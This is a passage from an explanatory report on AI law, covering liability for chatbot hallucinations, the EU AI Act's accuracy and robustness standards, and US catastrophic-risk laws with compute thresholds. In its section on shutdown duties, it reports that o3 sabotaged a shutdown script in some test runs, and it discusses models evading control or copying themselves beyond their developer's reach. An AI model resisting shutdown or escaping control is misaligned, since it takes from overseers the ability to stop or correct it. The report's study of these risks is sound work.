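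United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* argues that the word excuses developers by making a predictable fault sound like a quirk of the machine. Judges often use the word and still punish lawyers who cite hallucinated cases, so it doesn't excuse everyone. It is harder to tell whether it has helped developers.

NIST suggests that organisations, among other actions, verify the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during use, and avoid judging its abilities from anecdotes. These suggestions are voluntary, and NIST sets no acceptable rate of confabulation.

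The EU AI Act uses neither "hallucination" nor "confabulation". It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy only from high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot isn't one. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, but the Act doesn't require the machine's answers to be true. The preamble mentions the spread of false content as a possible systemic risk of the most capable models.

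### In court, a failure to check

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six nonexistent court decisions to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* says they used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. When the court questioned the citations, they filed purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion.

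Castel applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates chatbots. Under the rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Castel concluded that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

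For an engineer, a hallucination is a property of the model's output, but Rule 11 governs the lawyer's conduct. A lawyer whose software invents 50 cases does not violate the rule if she finds and deletes them all. Copying one fake case from a colleague's old brief may violate it, even if the lawyer never used AI.

The software's accuracy is a poor defence. In the New York case *LeTennier*, a lawyer told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate, and the court imposed a $5,000 fine for the inaccurate ones. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes the court as unimpressed, partly because counsel submitted many of the fake citations after learning of the problem.

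The penalty also depends on what lawyers do once somebody notices the hallucination, as shown by a selection of orders summarised by Vaquill AI, which sells legal data.

| Case | What the lawyers did about the error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Found it before the hearing, didn't tell the court and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, of which 90 days were served |
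| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported | $110,204 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Didn't accept responsibility or speak frankly | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Asked to correct the filing without disclosing that they had used AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |

Some judges are more lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which a majority of the Seventh Circuit only reminded a lawyer to take care. A dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of erroneous and hallucinated citations and wanted sanctions.

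### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely used list of decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. He had found 2,334 worldwide by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British list, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Most of the people in Charlotin's list have no lawyer. Vaquill AI counted the American entries in October and found 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

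The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

Part of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 for earlier years. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. If he dates cases consistently, he found roughly 25% of the pre-2026 cases after that year ended, and the latest quarters are probably the least complete. The list also can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI or how many fake cases went unnoticed.

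The errors are also changing. The Fifth Circuit observed in February that they now often take the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law (cited in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. In September, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

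Fake cases, which are non-factual, are easier to catch than real cases that are misdescribed. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, runs a free service that checks citations against more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. If a case is real, somebody has to read it to see whether it supports the argument. A misdescribed case is unfaithful in the same way as the library summary, except that the source is the court's opinion.

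### New rules for old duties

Courts have had to decide whether to write special rules or rely on existing ones. Florida changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. This duty covers invented cases and at least some distortions of real ones, and a judge can check for both without knowing anything about AI.

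California's Rule 10.430, adopted in 2025, governs the courts' own use of generative AI. A court that does not ban the technology must have a policy requiring judges and staff to take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material and correct any "erroneous or hallucinated output". The engineers' word "hallucinated" adds little here, because any hallucination worth correcting would also be erroneous.

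The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify how they use AI and decided against it. That decision makes sense if the duty to check citations applies to all filings anyway. A rule limited to AI could be harder to enforce, because the court would first have to establish what software the lawyer had used. Vaquill AI found that the record doesn't identify the software in most of the American cases involving lawyers.

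### A false statement about a person

The privacy organisation noyb has used the GDPR's accuracy principle against OpenAI. Its first complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about the complainant but couldn't correct the date.

The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, was far more serious. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer correctly included his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made it more believable to anyone who knew him.

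OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In 2024, a task force of Europe's data protection authorities concluded that such warnings help to prevent misunderstandings but aren't enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. Britain's ICO, by contrast, lets an organisation record an output as a statistically informed guess. The two positions are compatible if the label has to match how people will read the output. An employer can mark a score as a guess in a file that trained staff use, but Holmen's neighbours would have read ChatGPT's output as a plain statement that he was a murderer.

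Correction is difficult because, as Kalai and colleagues explain, the model has no entry for a birthday that someone could edit. It produces a date by estimating what text is likely to come next. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data at all, and that people's rights therefore apply to the whole system's inputs and outputs. Later that year, the European authorities jointly rejected this as a general rule and called for each model to be examined separately. The result for Holmen might be much the same either way, since a filter on the output would stop the false story without changing the model.

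Data protection law treats a hallucination as an inaccuracy only if it concerns an identifiable living person, so it would not cover false statements about the library. The fake opinions in *Mata* named real judges as their authors, so in Europe those judges could presumably have complained.

### A defective product

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive that covers software. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Someone who loses only money or reputation because of a false answer can't claim under it.

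It is unclear whether a false answer is a defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours rather than minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the paper it was printed on. The new directive's preamble likewise states that information is not a product.

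If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would cite this case. The injured person could reply that producing answers is a chatbot's purpose, whereas a newspaper is still a newspaper whatever it prints. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers could train models to abstain more often, which would support the injured person's claim because it suggests a safer way to build the product. The developer could answer that such a model would also refuse many questions it would have answered correctly.

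### The company behind the chatbot

The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Sue Rezin introduced in February as SB 3368, would apply to companies that use a chatbot in place of staff. Such a "proprietor" could not disclaim liability for "materially misleading, incorrect, contradictory, or harmful information" that causes a user financial loss or other demonstrable harm. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. The proprietor would owe nothing if it corrected the information and substantially repaired the harm within 30 days of hearing about it, unless somebody had suffered bodily harm.

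A proprietor is anyone who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot. The bill excludes developers that license their technology to a proprietor, so if a shop's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, the shop would be responsible. OpenAI would still count as the proprietor of ChatGPT, which it operates itself.

The bill doesn't mention hallucination, but one clause resembles what engineers call faithfulness. It requires the proprietor to ensure that the chatbot's information matches the company's formal policies, product details and terms of service. An inspector could test this by asking the chatbot 200 questions about refunds and comparing the answers with the refund policy.

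A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024 without a special law. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, but another page of the airline's website contradicted this. The airline suggested it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. Although the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Its finding didn't depend on whether the wrong answer was a hallucination or an outdated line in a script.

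Developers have had more success in American courts. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because it had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the answer. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent.

### Who is able to check

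The value of a warning depends on which kind of wrong a hallucination is supposed to be.

| Route | Who answers for it | What has to go wrong | Does a general warning about errors help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | The lawyer who signs | A filing cites law that doesn't support it, and the lawyer failed to check | No; it gives the lawyer more reason to check |
| GDPR accuracy | The organisation responsible for the data, here the developer | A false statement about an identifiable living person | Not enough by itself |
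| EU product liability | The manufacturer | A defect injures someone or damages property or data | Possibly, since courts consider how a product is presented |
| American defamation | The developer, if it was at fault | A false statement damages someone's reputation | It did in *Walters* |
| Illinois SB 3368 | The company that owns or runs the chatbot | False or misleading information harms someone | No |

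A duty on the user works well for lawyers. They can look up a case in minutes and are trained to read it, and a court can punish them if they don't check. The duty still works however good the software gets. If 2% of a tool's citations are fake, a brief with 20 of them has a 33% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.98²⁰). At 0.2%, the chance is still about 4%. But the rarer the fakes become, the less likely a busy lawyer is to look for them, as Bainbridge's work on automation would predict.

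The same duty is much harder on people who represent themselves, who may not know where to find a case or how to read one. It makes no sense for an airline's customers. Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer only against another page of the same website, and the tribunal saw no reason why he should trust one more than the other. The company has the policy and chose to use a chatbot, so it can more easily check the chatbot's answers against the policy.

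Neither duty would have helped Holmen. He could see that the story was false, but he couldn't correct it or find out who else had read it. Only the developer could change the system for everyone. A developer can't check each of the millions of answers its model gives, so a duty to prevent every false one would in effect require it to refuse most questions about private individuals, which may be a reasonable restriction.

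Making users and deployers responsible can also reduce the pressure on developers, unless users and deployers respond by choosing better software. To do that, they need to know which products fail. Vaquill AI counted 587 American cases involving lawyers, but only 117 of them name a tool. ChatGPT is the most common, but about 30 to 40 cases name products sold specifically to lawyers. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit instructed lawyers who discover an error to tell the court at once and disclose its source. If every court did the same and recorded the answer, law firms would at least know which products to ask their vendors about.

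## Who decides what "appropriate" accuracy and robustness means?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but gives no figure for either. Robustness is harder to specify because a system can withstand one kind of change in its inputs and fail under another.

### Noise, new data and attacks

Take software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Engineers would test its robustness in at least three ways.

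| Change | Example | Test | Where Article 15 covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | A blurred or badly exposed X-ray | Blur or darken the test images and compare the results | Paragraph 4, on robustness |
| Shift in the data | Patients in another country, or a new scanner | Use images from other hospitals | Probably paragraph 4 |
| Attack | Someone alters a few pixels so that the software misses the disease | Search for a small alteration that changes the answer | Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity |

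The strictest definition concerns a single input. Let *f*(*x*) be the system's prediction for input *x*, and let *d* measure the distance between two inputs. The system is robust at *x* within distance ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

The largest such ε is called the maximal safe radius. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) cites a version for text classifiers, where the changes are word substitutions.

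The radius is easy to calculate for a simple formula like the lender's credit score, with its pass mark of 550. An applicant with 556 points stays approved as long as her card use rises by no more than 4 percentage points, because each percentage point lowers her score by 1.5. If her file may understate her card use by up to ε percentage points and also overstate her income by up to ε thousand dollars, the two errors together can inflate her score by up to 1.5ε + 2ε = 3.5ε points. The safe radius then falls to about 1.7.

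Robustness is worth little without accuracy. If a lender's model approved everyone, no change to an application would alter its decision, but it would also approve people who wouldn't repay. Improving either accuracy or robustness can also reduce the other. For example, batch normalisation, a common training technique, can raise a model's accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

Nobody can determine a large neural network's robustness radius by inspecting its weights. Mathematical proofs are possible but rely on restrictive assumptions, and a tester who fails to find a harmful alteration hasn't shown that none exists.

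Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested software for kidney cancer against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained tuberculosis software on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. Both teams measured how much worse the software became at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. A hospital would learn little from the attacks about how well the kidney software would work on a new group of patients.

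### What Article 15 leaves open

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the full legal text, which requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the measure they used. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the article suggests using backups to achieve this.

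*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that engineers count resistance to attack as part of robustness, while the Act puts it under cybersecurity. A system that is easy to attack can still break Article 15, but under a different paragraph. The paragraph matters because the European Union used the Omnibus to add a shortcut to the Act. A provider that meets the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration under that law covers them. The shortcut doesn't cover the requirements on handling noise or shifts in the data.

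The European Commission's instructions to the standards bodies give "accuracy" yet another meaning. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines it as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". Statistical accuracy is only one possible measure of this. By this definition, a spam filter that labels every message as spam isn't accurate, even if its statistical accuracy is high because most of the messages are spam.

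The appropriate level of accuracy and robustness depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*). In the standardisation request, the state of the art means accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily include the latest research.

Suppose the tuberculosis software finds 95% of cases in the hospital where its developer tested it and 88% in other hospitals. For every 1,000 patients with the disease, it misses 70 more in the other hospitals. Several parties could help decide whether the software is robust enough.

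| Who | What they can decide | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | Which tests to run, and possibly the largest acceptable drop | They have not yet finished the standards on accuracy and robustness |
| The provider | Its own tests and threshold, if no standard sets them | It has to document them |
| Market surveillance authorities | Whether the software complies, once it is on sale | If the provider followed a harmonised standard, they must overcome the presumption that it complies |
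| Courts | What "appropriate" means in a particular dispute | Somebody has to bring a case first |

For most uses on the Act's list, providers also assess their own compliance. Until there are standards, the same company will usually choose the threshold and declare that its system has met it.

### Why one threshold won't fit every system

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards can't provide meaningful thresholds. Whoever sets a meaningful threshold first needs to know which aspect of performance has to stay stable, which changes the system will face and where people will use it. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it blocks some harmless videos. A shop looking for thieves may accept false alarms to miss fewer of them. A rule that performance may fall by at most five percentage points would mean something different in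 each case, and no one could apply it until someone chose how to measure performance.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of general standards that are still clear and prescriptive enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues think this is hardly feasible. They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, and more detailed standards for each field, which would list the changes a system is likely to face. The standards bodies would also keep a public repository of tests, benchmarks and known limitations, to which providers could add new methods between official updates.

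This would help a developer choose its tests, but somebody would still have to decide how large a drop is acceptable. Providers' entries in the repository would be informative only, so following them wouldn't create a presumption of compliance. Writing standards for each field would also add work for organisations that are already late with the general ones.

The standardisation request doesn't require standards bodies to set a numerical threshold either, so a standard could follow it closely and still leave the threshold to the provider. On accuracy, it calls for standards that require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own metrics and levels. On robustness, its specific instructions amount to covering everything in Article 15(4).

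Researchers who turn the article into checklists run into the same difficulty. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists checks such as whether the system has been stress-tested, whether somebody monitors changes in its data and whether anyone has tried to attack it. If the last check is read literally, a company could pass it by running the attacks and recording that most of them succeeded.

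### Systems that write their answers

The X-ray software gives one of a few answers, so a tester can count how often it is right. But a chatbot can word an answer in many ways and may answer the same question differently the next time. Paul and Nandy identify seven gaps in applying Articles 8 to 15 to generative systems. The gaps concern the oversight of fast agents, variable output, the origin of training data, updates that escape reassessment, robustness when there is no fixed set of answers, abilities that nobody foresaw, and bias in tone or emphasis.

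One study examined a high-risk chatbot that gave regulated advice and drew on 84,000 documents. Its operator rebuilt the document index every week. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the hallucination rate from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. Nobody reassessed the system. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and the model itself hadn't changed. But a system whose error rate more than doubles in six weeks doesn't seem to perform "consistently".

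Paul and Nandy propose that each provider declare its threshold and show how it arrived at it:

threshold = the higher of (floor) and (claimed level − tolerated drop)

The floor comes from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once there is one. Suppose a provider uses a floor of 90% and tolerates a drop of 3 points. If it claims that its chatbot resists 95% of test attacks, the threshold is 92%. If it claims only 85%, the threshold is the 90% floor.

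An authority could then challenge each number separately, which is better than having only a statement that the system is robust. But a provider can still lower its threshold as far as the floor by claiming less. If the provider also chooses the benchmark used to set the floor, it controls the whole calculation.

### Two missed deadlines and one standard

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, Europe's general and electrotechnical standards organisations, for standards on ten topics, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The organisations missed the April 2025 deadline. A revised request in June 2025 gave them until 31 August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's research service.

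In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by letting a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result at the enquiry stage, when stakeholders can comment on it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the enquiry must then wait for the next version. If a patients' group spots a weak test in a draft, companies may be able to rely on that test until the standard is revised.

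The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management for AI providers in any sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard supports Article 17, which governs how a provider organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that a product is accurate or robust. A provider can now have an officially recognised system for managing its tests, but the results those tests should give have not been settled.

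The other standards were still in development in late October. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first high-risk rules apply.

The delay directly affects some manufacturers. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer skip an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus text published by the Future of Life Institute, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can skip the assessment only if it has also applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements, so a quality management standard alone isn't enough.

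### How voluntary advice becomes a defence

American states have no counterpart to the Commission's request. Some legislators have instead given legal weight to documents that NIST wrote as voluntary advice. Ohio did something similar for data security in 2018, giving companies a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if they reasonably followed a recognised framework such as NIST's.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, since repealed, used NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a benchmark for whether a deployer's risk-management programme was reasonable. The law also gave a defence to a company that discovered and corrected a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. The company had to prove that it otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) or a comparable framework.

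Texas's AI law has a similar defence against its penalties, which reach $200,000 for a violation that can't be corrected. A company isn't liable for a violation that it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's supplement on generative AI or another recognised framework. It also isn't liable if it discovers the violation in other ways, such as testing or feedback, even if it doesn't follow NIST.

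Neither NIST document sets a level of accuracy or robustness. Paul and Nandy note that the framework describes what an organisation should do and leaves the technical details open. The supplement suggests more than 200 actions, and NIST doesn't expect every organisation to take all of them. Two expert witnesses could easily disagree about whether a company that took 120 of them had "substantially" complied. A developer that measured the drop from 95% to 88%, recorded it and assigned someone to monitor it could have a good case for compliance, even if it didn't change the software.

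The Texas defence also fits poorly with a law that mostly bans intentional wrongdoing, because a company that set out to discriminate doesn't need an internal review to discover it. The defence makes more sense for a large company whose managers find out what one team has done.

European officials have been less willing to accept this kind of document. A company could have used ISO/IEC 42001 to support its defence in Colorado, but the European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's rules on quality management, as it told the European Ombudsman in February 2026. It found that the two texts differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for.

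The Texas legislature also tied its defence to the "most recent version" of the NIST supplement, so NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas. NIST answers to the federal government. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework. A similar edit to the supplement would change what a Texas company has to do to use the defence.

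### Who should write the standards

EU legislators have left the technical details of product laws to standards bodies since 1985. A committee of specialists can revise a test much faster than Parliament can amend a law. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that writing standards takes technical and industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards.

The Ombudsman was investigating a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group objected that a few large companies dominate the committee drafting the AI standards. It also objected that the public can't read the committee's minutes or find out who employs its experts, even though the standards could affect people's fundamental rights.

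The Commission replied that it had no record of the experts' employers. It cited a 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the group wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount also treats someone who attends occasionally the same as someone whose employer pays for months of drafting.

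Still, companies share the committee with other organisations. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. But the Commission acknowledges that such organisations still find it difficult to contribute, particularly to international standards, because the process is long and taking part is expensive.

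In principle, the public now has better access to finished standards. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering a standard only after the Official Journal has cited it, which excludes drafts and minutes. Under this interpretation, people outside the process can demand a standard only when it is too late to change it. They can comment on drafts during the enquiry, but may have to pay to read them. iTeh Standards, for example, sells *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft linked to the AI Act.

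The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make the process more transparent. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so she didn't have to decide whether a standards committee is the right body to make these choices.

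Technical specialists are probably the right people to choose test methods. They know how many hospitals a developer should include in a test of X-ray software and which measure to use. But knowledge of machine learning gives them no special authority to decide whether 70 more missed cases in every 1,000 are acceptable. That depends on what happens to those patients and on whether a radiologist or nobody would otherwise read the X-rays.

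Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission decide, by adopting "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. Representatives of the member states vote on these specifications first, and anyone can read them free of charge. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning to adopt any, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. The Commission could use this power to set thresholds for the few uses where errors do the most harm, and leave the test methods to CEN and CENELEC.

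## How did catastrophic risk and loss of control enter the law?

The AI Act sets a threshold for the computation used to train general-purpose models, though it gives no figure for accuracy or robustness. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has capabilities that bring "systemic risk". Three American states use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify models that might contribute to a catastrophe. These laws contain the legal terms closest to AI safety research, whose concerns include models that deceive their developers or escape their control.

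### Systemic risk in the AI Act

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. The AI Act applies the phrase to general-purpose models, which companies can build into many products. Under Article 3(65), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale to the companies and products that depend on a model. The effect can come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

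Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model could therefore stop meeting the definition when competitors release more capable ones, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model as presenting a systemic risk if suitable tests and benchmarks show high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Crossing the training threshold creates only a presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest it by showing from the model's capabilities that it doesn't present a systemic risk.

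Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The maximum fines are the same as for breaking the high-risk rules.

### A duty to be able to switch it off

California's legislature tried to go further with the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable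 gravity counted too. The bill didn't specify how many casualties were "mass".

Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version of the model that the developer controlled. The developer also had to describe in advance when it would carry out a shutdown and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. An inspector could have checked compliance by ordering a drill and timing it.

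Researchers also want to know whether the model itself would resist, and they call it corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2025 Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow a shutdown, but the model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. OpenAI could still have stopped o3 by turning off its servers, so a developer can comply with a duty like California's even if its model fails the researchers' test.

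The shutdown duty also didn't cover copies outside the developer's control, such as downloaded or stolen ones. If a model copied itself to someone else's servers, the developer could complete a "full shutdown" while that copy kept running. The bill did treat an "escape of the model weights" as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to singling out the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

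### One definition in three states

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a less demanding law with the same computing threshold. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
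- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition. New York's governor signed the first version of the state's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced the term "critical harm" with California's term, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

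| Law | Term | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Duties since August 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 | Critical harm | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| New York, first version | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Replaced in March 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force since January 2026 |
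| New York, as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

These figures cover only severity, which is half of risk as engineers define it. For probability, the states have the words "foreseeable and material".

The harm must also come from a "single incident". If a model carried out 200 unrelated frauds that each took $10 million, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no one fraud would come near the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that a July 2025 draft of the bill also counted a "scheme, or course of conduct", which might have covered these frauds.

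None of the three states sets a maximum level of catastrophic risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and manages the risk. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company that publishes a lax framework and follows it may well have complied with the law.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether developers keep to their frameworks, and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois partly fixes this. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state to require independent audits, which will take place every year. The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied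 with the law, but not whether the model is safe. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Counting the operations

Engineers can estimate the computation used in training with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

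For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, close to the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 2024, the result is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

| Law | Threshold | Does it cover this model? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| California, SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | No |
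| California's SB 53, New York and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations | No |

SB 1047 also had a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but only for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations in initial training.

The three state laws count operations from the original training and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If the developer used another 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.01 × 10²⁶ and all three laws would cover the model.

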